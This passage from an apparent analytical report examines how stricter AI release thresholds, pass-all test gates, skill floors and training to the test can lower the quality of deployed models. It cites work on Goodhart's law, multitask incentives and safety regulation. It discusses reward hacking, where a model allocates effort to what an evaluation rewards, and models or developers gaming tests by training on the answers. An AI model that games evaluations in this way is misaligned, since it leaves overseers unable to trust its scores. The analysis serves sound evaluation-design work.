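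*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the earlier work to two cases where quality and error need not be independent. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal with means of zero, and quality has the larger variance. The average quality of passing models then grows without limit as the threshold rises, whatever the covariance between quality and error. This agrees with the formula for normal distributions, because the larger variance of quality guarantees a positive correlation between score and quality.

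In the second case, quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error depends on quality as follows, for x of at least η, the smallest possible error:

P(X > x | Q = q) = exp(−q × [(x/η)^(b−1) − 1])

Across the whole pool, the error follows a power law with density exponent b > 2. But large errors come mainly from the worst models, because the probability above shrinks very quickly unless q is close to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average quality of passing models eventually falls like (η/t)^(b−1) as the threshold t rises, approaching the lowest possible quality. If b is 3, doubling an already very high threshold divides the average by about four.

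They point out that this decline is faster when the tail is lighter, meaning b is larger. So we can't judge the danger from how heavy the error's tail is across the whole pool unless we also know which models have the large errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse case, in which quality has no lower limit. The error in the test score has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heavier for worse models. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the passing models falls without limit. A validation study that found no bias and equal variance at every quality level would not reveal the problem.

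These theorems don't show that AI tests have errors of this kind, and both worst cases use distributions chosen to produce the result. The noisy-middle example is more ordinary. To dismiss it, a sceptic would have to show that a test is about as reliable for mediocre models as for excellent ones. A high correlation between score and quality across the pool would not be enough to show this.

### Beating a rival by a larger multiple

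A stricter rule can lower average quality even when the selector measures every candidate perfectly. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies hiring committees that underrate applicants from one group. In its example, two university departments each interview one applicant from the underrated group and one rival every year. Each person's quality is independently 1, 5, 9 or 13, with equal probability. Department A hires the underrated applicant only if they are more than twice as good as the rival, and Department B only if they are more than three times as good.

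Four of the sixteen possible pairs meet Department A's rule: (5, 1), (9, 1), (13, 1) and (13, 5), with the applicant's quality listed first and the rival's second. The average quality of the applicants it hires is therefore 10. Department B's stricter rule also excludes the last pair, because 13 is less than three times 5, and this lowers its average to 9.

A threshold defined as a multiple of the rival's quality is different for each rival. If the rival's quality is 1, raising the multiple from two to three raises the required level from 2 to 3, which excludes nobody. If the rival's quality is 5, the required level rises from 10 to 15, which excludes even the best applicant. Raising a fixed threshold on the applicant's own quality could not lower the average, because it always removes the worst of those who pass.

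The rule is still a fixed threshold on the ratio of the two qualities. On a logarithmic scale, this ratio is the applicant's quality minus the rival's, so the rival's quality acts as an independent error in a test of the applicant. The gaps between the four possible qualities matter because they keep this error from having a log-concave distribution. If both qualities were spread evenly over the whole range from 1 to 13, the error would be log-concave, and the stricter rule would raise the average from 9.3 to 9.7. Kleinberg and Raghavan also avoid the problem in their main analysis, where quality follows a power law.

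A release gate resembles this one if it requires a new model to beat the one it would replace by some multiple. If all the candidates would replace the same model, the rule is a single threshold on their quality, and with perfect measurement, raising the multiple cannot lower the average quality of the approved models. But if a company applies the rule across many products, each with a different existing model, raising the multiple could lower that average. The company would then reject some of its best new models because the models they would replace were already fairly good.

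## What changes when the gates test different tasks?

A developer may use a coding test to decide whether to release a model that will mostly answer customers' questions. If skills are normally distributed, this mismatch makes a stricter threshold harmful only when test scores are negatively correlated with deployed quality.

### Skills, weights and correlations

A model's skills can be written as a list of numbers, x. The test gives each skill a weight, and the score S is the weighted sum a'x. Deployment gives the same skills different weights, so deployed quality Q is b'x. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how much each skill varies across the pool and how each pair of skills varies together. If the skills are normally distributed, then

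A(t) = mean of Q + [b'Σa / √(a'Σa)] × λ(z)

where λ(z) is again the average standardised score of the passing models. Tallis proved the underlying result in 1965, and *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) restates it. The product b'Σa has the same sign as r, the correlation between score and quality, so it determines whether a stricter gate raises or lowers the average. Independent noise in the score weakens the effect but can't change its sign.

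The product Σa shows which skills rise and which fall as the threshold goes up. Suppose coding, reasoning and caution (the habit of asking before a risky step) each have an SD of 1. Coding and reasoning have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of −0.3 with caution. If the score is coding plus reasoning, Σa is (1.6, 1.6, −0.6), so a stricter gate selects models that are better at coding and reasoning but less cautious.

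Whether that is a good trade depends on b. If caution makes up 60% of deployed quality and coding and reasoning 20% each, b'Σa is 0.28 and a stricter gate helps. If caution makes up 80% and the others 10% each, b'Σa is −0.16 and a stricter gate hurts. Dropping the reasoning test would then make the harm slightly smaller for the same share of models passing, because that test makes the gate better at finding models that are strong in coding and reasoning, and those models tend to lack caution.

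### The angle between test and deployment

With only two skills, a single angle can describe how far the test and the job diverge. Let both skills have an SD of 1 and a correlation of c. The test measures only the first, so a = (1, 0), and deployment has weights b = (cos θ, sin θ). At 0 degrees the job uses only the tested skill, and at 90 degrees it uses only the other one. Then

b'Σa = cos θ + c sin θ

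The table shows the resulting correlation between score and deployed quality.

| Angle θ | c = 0.5 | c = 0 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 60° | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 75° | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

When c is −0.5, the effect of raising the threshold changes sign at 63.4 degrees, where the untested skill counts for twice as much as the tested one. Beyond that angle, every increase in the threshold lowers average quality. When c is zero or higher, no angle up to 90 degrees produces a reversal. Even a test of a skill the job never uses helps if the two skills are positively correlated, and it has no effect if they are uncorrelated.

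People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, according to a long line of psychological research cited in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Whether AI models' benchmark scores follow the same pattern is an empirical question. Even if they do, the pattern needn't extend to behaviours such as caution. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it might not, although one model can't establish a correlation.

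Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) also use an angle in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies systems that learn by maximising a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. They measure the angle between the two rewards after removing differences that no possible behaviour could reveal. When the angle is below 90 degrees, training on the proxy almost always improves the true reward at first. In 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments, the true reward later fell. Selection from a normally distributed pool can't start out helpful and later become harmful in this way.

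### How much the tested skill has to matter

Weights are easier to interpret than angles. If the tested skill has a weight of w in deployed quality, the untested skill has a weight of 1 − w, and both have the same SD, a reversal requires

c < −w / (1 − w)

A reversal requires a correlation below −0.25 when the tested skill is 20% of the job, and below −0.5 when it is a third. If the tested skill is half the job or more, a reversal is impossible because the correlation would have to be below −1.

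That last guarantee depends on the equal SDs. In general, the right-hand side is multiplied by the SD of the tested skill divided by the SD of the untested one. If the untested skill varies twice as much, a correlation below −0.5 is enough for a reversal even when the two skills matter equally. A shortlist of candidates who are similar in the tested skill but still differ widely in the untested one is therefore more prone to a reversal than the full pool.

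The normal case that Majka and El-Mhamdi study, in which the score is quality plus an error, also shows how demanding the condition is. A reversal requires the average error to fall by more than one point for each one-point rise in quality, which means that better models must score lower on average.

All of this assumes normal distributions. In the five-model example, the two skills count equally and have a correlation of −0.27. Given their standard deviations, the formula predicts a reversal only if the correlation is below −0.67, so it wrongly predicts no reversal here.

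### Requiring a pass on most tests, or on all of them

Release gates usually combine several tests. Pollanen models a gate that clears a candidate if it passes at least r of k tests. Every candidate is either acceptable or flawed. A flawed candidate passes any given test with probability p, and an acceptable one fails it with probability η. To allow the tests to err together, Pollanen gives candidate i a hidden score on test j:

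√ρ × θᵢ + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢⱼ

Here θ and ε are both standard normal. A candidate keeps the same θ on every test, but ε is drawn anew for each one. A candidate passes a test if its hidden score exceeds a cut-off, which is higher for flawed candidates. A higher θ means that a flawed candidate's flaw is harder to detect, or that an acceptable candidate's competence is easier to detect. The correlation ρ between a candidate's hidden scores on different tests is the same for flawed and acceptable candidates.

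Precision is the chance that a cleared candidate is acceptable:

precision = 1 / (1 + Ω × q/σ)

where Ω is the number of flawed candidates per acceptable one, q is the share of flawed candidates that clear the gate, and σ is the share of acceptable ones that do. If quality is 1 for acceptable models and 0 for flawed ones, precision is the average passing quality.

Pollanen's proof that precision rises with r is easiest to follow when the tests are independent. If candidates are grouped by the number of tests they pass, each additional pass multiplies a group's ratio of acceptable to flawed candidates by (1 − η)(1 − p) / (pη), which is about 44 when p is 0.3 and η is 0.05. Among the cleared candidates, the group with the fewest passes therefore has the worst ratio, and raising r by one removes exactly that group.

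With correlated tests, each candidate has its own chance of passing a test, and that chance depends on θ. If ρ is the same in both groups, the ratio of acceptable to flawed candidates is higher among those with a higher chance of passing. An extra pass is evidence that a candidate's chance is high, so the ratio still rises with the number of passes.

Correlation nevertheless means that high precision requires more tests. Pollanen calculates how many are needed for 99% precision with a pass-all gate, which requires a model to pass every test. The pool has 100 flawed candidates for each acceptable one, and p and η are 0.3 and 0.05 as before.

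| Correlation ρ | Tests needed | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

When tests are correlated, a flaw that gets past one will probably get past the next, so each new test removes few flawed models but still gives every acceptable model another chance to fail by accident.

Pollanen warns that precision need not rise with r if the two groups have different correlations, and advises checking every possible r in that case. If θ's effect is more spread out among flawed models than acceptable ones, flawed models' results are more strongly correlated, and more of those models have extreme results, including passing almost everything. A very high pass count can then be evidence that a model is flawed.

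Different correlations don't guarantee a reversal, however. Combining Pollanen's figures for 20 tests gives a pool in which acceptable models' results are independent and flawed models' results have a correlation of 0.3. With ten flawed candidates for each acceptable one, precision rises from about 69% when the gate requires 15 passes to about 97% when it requires all 20. The precision of a pass-all gate would eventually fall as the developer added tests, but 20 tests are too few for that to happen.

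### A few bad models that pass every test

A small group of bad models that pass every test can cause a reversal with only 20 tests. Suppose a pool has 100 good models and 1,000 bad ones. The good models pass each test independently with probability 0.95. Ten of the bad models pass every test, perhaps because their developers trained them on the answers. The other 990 pass each test independently with probability 0.3.

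| Passes required | Good models cleared | Bad models cleared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 57.5 | 63% |
| 12 | 100 | 15.1 | 87% |
| 15 | 100 | 10.0 | 91% |
| 18 | 92 | 10.0 | 90% |
| 19 | 74 | 10.0 | 88% |
| 20 | 36 | 10.0 | 78% |

Raising the number of required passes to about 15 works as intended, because it removes ordinary bad models and hardly any good ones. Beyond that, almost no ordinary bad models remain, and the ten bad models that pass every test also pass any gate built from them. Each further increase therefore removes almost only good models.

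Precision falls less when good models rarely fail. If they passed each test with probability 0.99, precision would drop only from 91% to 89%. A pass-all gate is therefore much less risky for a team with very reliable tests.

That team would see little sign of the problem in the usual statistics. The ten exceptional models raise the bad models' average pass rate only from 30% to 30.7%. Among bad models, the correlation between passing one test and passing another is about 0.02. From these figures, the team would probably conclude that its tests were independent, and therefore that requiring all 20 passes was the most trustworthy rule.

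Adding tests to a pass-all gate has a similar effect. In this pool, precision peaks at 87% with six tests, then falls to 78% with 20 and about 6% with 100, because good models become less likely to pass every test while the ten bad models still pass.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same logic in other fields. In one example, archaeologists test a Roman pot for a trace element that indicates British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, the potters added the element, so the test is positive 90% of the time wherever the clay came from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results in a row. With further positive results, adulteration becomes the more likely explanation, and confidence falls back towards 50%.

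It stops at 50% because half of the adulterated pots are British. If 80% were British, it would stop at 80%. The mix of models that always pass matters just as much for a release gate. If that group also included ten good models, a pass-all gate's precision would fall towards 50% instead of zero as the developer added tests.

### Averages and floors

Pollanen notes that an r-of-k gate doesn't justify waiving requirements that are each mandatory. If one test covers coding and another covers safety, passing one doesn't make up for failing the other.

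An average lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* calls such rules compensatory. A *floor* is a minimum on one tested skill that a high score elsewhere cannot offset. The geometric mean, which *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses in its release score for AI agents, falls between the two. A model that scores 95 on one skill and 45 on another has an ordinary average of 70 and a geometric mean of about 65. The geometric mean penalises the weakness more, but the model would still clear a pass mark of 65, whereas a floor of 50 on each skill would reject it.

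Floors are most useful when the skills conflict. Suppose two skills each have an SD of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, with the first making up 20% of deployed quality and the second 80%. By the weight condition, raising a threshold on the first skill alone must lower average quality. Manjunath and Wilhelm (2012), in *Moments Calculation For the Doubly Truncated Multivariate Normal Density*, derive the averages of several correlated skills when each has its own cut-off. The table applies their formula to a gate on the first skill, with and without a floor on the second. Each skill is measured in SDs from its pool mean, and quality is the weighted average of the two.

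| Threshold on first skill | Second skill, no floor | Second skill, floor at −1 | Second skill, floor at 0 | Quality, no floor | Quality, floor at −1 | Quality, floor at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.16 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.76 | −0.19 | 0.49 | −0.31 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 2 | −1.19 | −0.36 | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.17 | 0.78 |

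With no floor, tightening the first gate from 0 to 2 lowers the average of the second skill by 0.79 SD. A floor at the pool's mean reduces that loss to 0.19 SD because it excludes the models that would have lowered the average. The gain in the first skill then outweighs the loss in the second, so a stricter first gate improves overall quality. The lower floor reduces the harm but doesn't remove the reversal, since quality drops from 0.20 to 0.14 when the first gate is introduced and recovers only partly as the gate gets stricter.

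The drawback of this protection is that fewer candidates pass. With the first threshold at 1, the gate passes 16% of candidates without a floor but only 3.1% with the floor at the mean. The protection also depends on the developer being able to test the second skill accurately, and a floor does not directly protect a skill that nobody tests.

### When an average does better

A developer that can measure both skills could instead use a weighted average of the two. If it passed the same 3.1% of candidates, the correct weights of 20% and 80% would give a quality of 1.62, compared with 0.67 from the two separate cut-offs. Equal weights would give 1.13. Putting 90% of the weight on the first skill would give −0.29, which is worse than choosing at random. In this example, an average beats random choice as long as the first skill gets less than about 78% of the weight.

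*A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) compared these rules in animal breeding, with selection based on either a weighted index of traits or a separate minimum for each trait. The correctly weighted index never produced a smaller total gain than the separate minimums, and its advantage was largest when the traits were negatively correlated. With two equally important traits and 10% of the animals kept, the index was 3% more efficient at a correlation of 0.5 and 22% more efficient at −0.5. With half the animals kept, it was 43% more efficient at −0.5.

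The index could still make an individual trait worse. Young describes an index for sheep that combined fleece weight with the number of crimps, or waves, in the wool. Breeders who used it could expect fewer crimps in later generations. To avoid that, they could instead set minimums for the two traits that would improve fleece weight while keeping the number of crimps constant.

These comparisons measure value as a weighted sum, which is the case most favourable to an average. A weighted sum describes some deployments poorly, because excellent coding doesn't compensate users for a model that deletes their files. A floor is also safer when nobody knows the right weights, since a developer can set a minimum standard for caution without deciding how much coding ability would make up for a lack of it.

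Several proposed release rules therefore combine an overall score with requirements that a high score can't offset. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) requires a system to reach a minimum overall score and a minimum on every dimension, because a system could otherwise pass on its average while failing on one dimension. *MedSkillAudit* (2026) rejects any AI tool for medical research that fails a veto test, whatever its score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* caps an agent's score below the approval threshold if the agent breaks a blocking rule. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting averages only as secondary summaries, since even a geometric mean doesn't enforce an absolute requirement.

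When a test already requires a high average, adding a floor for each part may change little in practice. *EverydayBench* (2026) grades AI agents on everyday digital work. Each part of a task gets a score from 1 to 5, and a run passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Removing the floor raised the pass rate only from 31.72% to 32.06%, a difference of five runs, because a run that averages 4.25 out of 5 rarely has a part that scores below 3. Raising the floor to 4 cut the pass rate to 28.78%.

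## What happens when developers train their models to clear the threshold?

When the candidates are fixed, a stricter threshold can lower the average quality of passing models without making any single model worse. But a developer whose model falls short can train it further on the skills that the tests cover, and this may improve or damage the skills that they miss.

### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

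Economists call this a multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

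Which side is right depends on how the tasks interact. Two tasks compete if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, as when both take time from the same working day. A larger reward for the measured task then draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the same reward increases effort on both.

Suppose the employer can measure task 1 exactly and task 2 not at all. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. Let C₁₂ be how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on task 2 itself. The best reward per unit of task 1 is then

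B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

The employer loses C₁₂ / C₂₂ units of effort on task 2 for each extra unit of task 1. If task 2 is valuable enough, the best reward is zero or negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why homeowners seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. The bonus would draw attention away from careful work, which is harder to measure. A flat wage works better if the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

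A release gate, unlike a bonus, gives no reward for points above the threshold, so a developer whose model would pass anyway has no reason to change its training.

### A training budget split between two skills

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a training budget of B. It spends e₁ on the tested skill and e₂ on the untested one, with these results:

S = 20√e₁, U = 20√e₂, e₁ + e₂ = B

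Each skill grows with the square root of the spending on it, so doubling a skill takes four times the spending. Deployed quality Q is the mean of S and U. The developer wants the highest Q it can get from a model that passes.

With a budget of 10, the best choice is an even split, which gives a score and a quality of 44.7 each. To reach a threshold of 50, the developer has to move 1.25 units to the tested skill, and quality falls to 44.4. To reach 60, it has to put nine of its ten units into the tested skill, and quality falls to 40.

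The loss accelerates because S² + U² = 400B, so each extra point of score lowers the untested skill by S/U points. That is about 1.3 points at a score of 50 and 3 points at a score of 60.

Now add a developer with a budget of 20, whose even split gives a score and a quality of 63.2.

| Threshold | Untested skill, smaller developer | Quality, smaller developer | Quality, larger developer | Average passing quality |
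|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 38.7 | 44.4 | 63.2 | 53.8 |
| 60 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 63.2 | 51.6 |
| 63 | 5.6 | 34.3 | 63.2 | 48.8 |
| 64 | cannot pass | – | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 80 | cannot pass | – | 60.0 | 60.0 |

As the threshold rises to 63, the average falls because the smaller developer keeps passing with a worse and worse model. The average jumps at 64 because the smaller developer can no longer pass, since it would score only 63.2 even if it spent its whole budget on the tested skill. After that the average falls again, as the larger developer starts to spend less on the untested skill. A gatekeeper who compared thresholds of 44 and 64 would conclude that strictness helps, but comparing 44 and 60 would lead to the opposite conclusion.

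Here the selection effect raises the average, but the training response lowers it by more. If both models had stayed as they were at a threshold of 44, raising the threshold to 60 would have rejected the weaker one and increased the average by 9.3 points. Instead, the smaller developer retrains its model and passes with a worse one, which reduces the average by 11.6 points.

The stricter gate can also add a bad release, which is impossible when the candidates are fixed. If a model counts as bad when its quality is below 42, the gate releases no bad models at a threshold of 44 and one at 60.

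In this example, training for the test cannot improve a model, because each developer already makes the best model its budget allows. A stricter threshold can improve a model only if the developer would otherwise have made a worse one than its budget allows, or if the developer responds by spending more. If the smaller developer increased its budget by about 12%, it could reach a threshold of 60 with no loss of quality.

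*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the fixed-budget argument to any number of skills. It treats the AI model as the worker, which divides limited effort according to a mixture of what its designer values and what the evaluation rewards. The paper proves that skills outside the evaluation never get more effort than they would in the best allocation, and generally get less. In the two-skill example, if the test and the designer's aims had equal influence, a model with a budget of 10 would spend 8 on the tested skill and reach a quality of 42.4 instead of 44.7.

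Wang and Huang conclude that this distortion is structural and that designers can't fix it. But they assume a fixed budget and that effort on one skill never improves another, so their result can't show that real training has no useful side effects. They also argue that tests will cover a shrinking share of what matters as AI agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair did, 10 tools would create at least 55 aspects of quality and 100 tools at least 5,050. Five tests per tool would cover up to 50 of the 55 but only up to 500 of the 5,050. But many of those interactions may hardly matter to users, so counting them probably exaggerates the loss.

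### The cheapest way to raise a score

Suppose instead that a developer cares only about passing at the lowest cost. As before, a holds the test's weights on each skill and b the weights in deployment. Let d be the change in each skill, and let training cost ½d'Cd, where the matrix C records how costly each skill is to change and how the costs interact. To raise the score by g points, the developer minimises this cost subject to a'd = g. The solution is

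d = g × C⁻¹a / (a'C⁻¹a)

so deployed quality changes by

b'd = g × b'C⁻¹a / (a'C⁻¹a)

The denominator is always positive, so training for the test improves deployed quality if b'C⁻¹a is positive and harms it if b'C⁻¹a is negative. The same inverse matrix determines how effort responds to rewards in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

The selection effect depends instead on b'Σa, where Σ describes how skills vary across the existing candidates, so it can differ in sign from the training effect. Suppose two skills have equal SDs and equal training costs, and the tested one makes up 20% of deployed quality. Let c be the correlation between the two skills across candidates, and suppose that training the tested skill up by one point lowers the untested one by k points. A candidate that scores one point higher than another is then better by 0.2 + 0.8c points of quality on average, but training a model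 to score one point higher improves its quality by 0.2 − 0.8k.

| Correlation across the pool (c) | Competition in training (k) | Quality per point of score, comparing candidates | Quality per point of score, from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The second row resembles the example of the two developers above. The developer with more money has the model that is better at both skills, so the skills are positively correlated across the pool, yet each developer has to give up some of one skill to get more of the other. The third row could describe a pool of specialised models whose developers could have trained both skills together cheaply.

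The two signs always agree if C is proportional to the inverse of Σ, which means that the combinations of skills that vary most across the pool are also the easiest to change. Nothing guarantees this, so we can't tell from even a very large study of existing models what training for the test will do.

The formula also gives the same sign no matter how far the model starts below the threshold. But real training can help at first and then do harm, as it sometimes did in the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues.

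### Which test items should count most?

If developers respond to a test, its designer can influence their training by choosing how much each item counts. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to find the best weights for a benchmark. A designer publishes a weighted score, and a laboratory then chooses its training to raise that score. The laboratory dislikes risk, so noisy items discourage it from investing. The best weights are

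v* = (M + γN)⁻¹Mw

Here w is the value that society places on each item, N is the covariance of the noise in the results, and γ is the laboratory's aversion to risk. The matrix M records improvability, meaning how much each item's result rises when the designer puts more weight on that item or another. For a single item with improvability x and noise variance s, the formula reduces to

v* = w × x / (x + γs)

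An item should therefore count for nearly its full social value if it is easy to improve and can be measured precisely, and for a smaller share of that value if it is hard to improve or its measurement is noisy.

The formula also covers an untested skill if we treat it as an item with unlimited noise, which makes its best weight zero. If the other item has no noise, its best weight is w₁ + w₂ × M₁₂/M₁₁, which is its own value plus the value of its side effect on the untested skill. With values of 0.2 for the tested skill and 0.8 for the untested one, and a side effect of −0.5, the best weight is −0.2, so a designer would do better to drop the test than to reward high scores on it.

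Haupt and colleagues then estimate value, improvability and noise for the questions in OLMES, a collection of standard benchmarks, using a different source for each:

- **Value:** a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they want AI to take over and where they want to stay involved. A language model matched each question to the five kinds of work it draws on most.
- **Improvability:** versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that differ in the amount of one kind of training. A straight-line fit for each question gives the cost of raising the chance of a correct answer.
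- **Noise:** eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differ only in their random seed.

Few of the questions draw on the work where people most welcome AI. When value was judged by how much workers want automation, only 6% of the weight fell on activities where they want both automation and assistance, while more than a quarter fell on activities where they want little or no AI. For each of the 52 mathematics questions in a sample of 317, some general-knowledge question was at least as valuable on both counts and more valuable on one.

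Improvement costs also vary widely. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest method for 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35.4% and more pretraining for 14.3%. The median cost of a ten-point rise in the chance of a correct answer was about $850, $10,400 and $25,000 respectively. Scoring models by a plain average of all questions would therefore tend to steer laboratories towards whatever fine-tuning can improve cheaply. After adjusting for difficulty, questions in HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the best ending for a passage, were about three times as noisy as those in MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

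These findings can help audit a benchmark, but they don't show whether training for one question harms performance on another. Haupt and colleagues estimate each question's improvability separately and don't calculate the best weights. They also exclude questions on which results got worse with more training. These and the questions that the models nearly always got right or wrong made up 16.4% of the total. The models are far smaller than current leading ones, and the value estimates cover only workers. The theory also assumes that every extra point of score is rewarded, so it can guide what goes into a gate's score but not where to set the threshold.

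### A weak safety floor can make a product less safe

A stricter rule can backfire even when the test measures exactly the right thing. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a product that two companies build in turn. A generalist makes a general-purpose model with some level of safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Before the companies start, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both.

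In their worked example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no floor, the final level is 0.50. A floor of 0.49 that applies only to the specialist's finished product lowers the final level to 0.49.

Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. To make the mechanism easier to follow, the table below applies their equations to the case where each company gets half.

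| Floor on generalist | Floor on specialist | Safety from generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
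| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no floor, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so any safety work the generalist skips is missing from the final product. With a floor of 0.49, the specialist has to reach 0.49 even if the generalist does nothing. By doing nothing, the generalist saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. A floor of 0.30 has no effect, because the generalist would then lose 0.10 in revenue by doing nothing, for the same saving.

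With an equal split, the floor backfires when it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. Final safety drops suddenly at 0.375 and then rises with the floor, whereas in the two-developer example quality declines gradually and then jumps.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split of revenue that gives both companies a share, some floor on the specialist lowers final safety, but a floor at or above the unregulated level of safety never does. In the table, a floor of 1.00 on the specialist alone doubles final safety, but the generalist gets all the profit. Adding a floor of 0.50 on the generalist gives the same safety and leaves both companies better off than with no regulation. Without the rules, each company would have liked to promise more safety work but couldn't trust the other to do its part.

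The proof covers one generalist and one specialist, and the backfiring might not occur if the specialist could switch to a safer base model. In a simulation with three specialists and one generalist, a floor on the specialists lowered safety in two of the three uses. The result is therefore most relevant to a gate that checks only finished products whose makers all depend on the same base model.

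### Training that also improves untested skills

The best reason to doubt that training for a test damages other skills is that skills may help one another. Training on mathematics, for example, could teach a model to check its steps, which is useful in many other tasks. Recent experiments with language models have found both benefits and harm to other skills.

Training different models in the same way for the same test can have opposite effects on their other skills. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a reasoning task, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell.

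Cheng and colleagues suggest that training changes which problem-solving strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. Such a change would improve performance on tasks that need a preferred strategy and reduce it on tasks that need a neglected one.

The effect on other skills also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning transferred their gains to other tasks much better than models trained to imitate worked answers, which often lost other abilities. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning does less damage, but finds only limited gains outside mathematics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), performance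 in coding and science barely improved, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

Training on one skill may also improve another without the reverse being true. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on science, logic or puzzles also improved mathematics, but logic and puzzle skills hardly improved with training on anything else. If that holds more widely, a logic test would be safer to train for than a mathematics test. But these experiments mostly use tasks with correct answers, so they provide little evidence about habits such as asking before a risky step.

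To learn whether a particular gate raises or lowers deployed quality, someone would have to measure how much that quality changes for each point training adds to the score. A developer could take two copies of a model that narrowly fails, train one to pass, and spend the same budget improving the other as if the gate didn't exist. The two could then be compared on untested skills and in real use. This would be better than comparing one model before and after training, because the developer might have improved it even without the gate. The experiment would need several developers and base models, since Qwen and Gemma responded so differently. To find out whether the gate also makes developers spend more, it would have to let the budgets vary.

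The experiment should also record how each developer raised its score. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the score but not the true outcome, from improvement, which changes both. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a clear case of gaming, in which a South Carolina teacher was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to a state test.

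Developers are likely to choose whichever method raises their score most for the money. In the model of *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), a rule that rewards the right qualities works well if that method is real improvement but runs into difficulty if it is gaming. Private or randomised tests can make gaming more expensive, but a developer with a fixed budget may still neglect the skills that no test covers.

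## What does passing signal when developers know more than the gatekeeper?

A developer that has used its own model for weeks may know how often the model ignores instructions, even if none of the gatekeeper's tests measure this. The gatekeeper doesn't know, but it can see which developers are willing to do the work needed to meet the threshold. Whether that willingness is a good sign depends mostly on which developers find it easy to pass.

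### Spence's condition

Spence developed the economic theory of signalling in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his main example. Employers can see how long an applicant studied but not how productive the applicant will be. Suppose studying teaches nothing useful for the job but comes more easily to productive people. Employers can then offer higher pay to anyone who reaches a level of education that only productive people find worth the effort. Those who reach it are more productive on average, even though studying didn't make them so.

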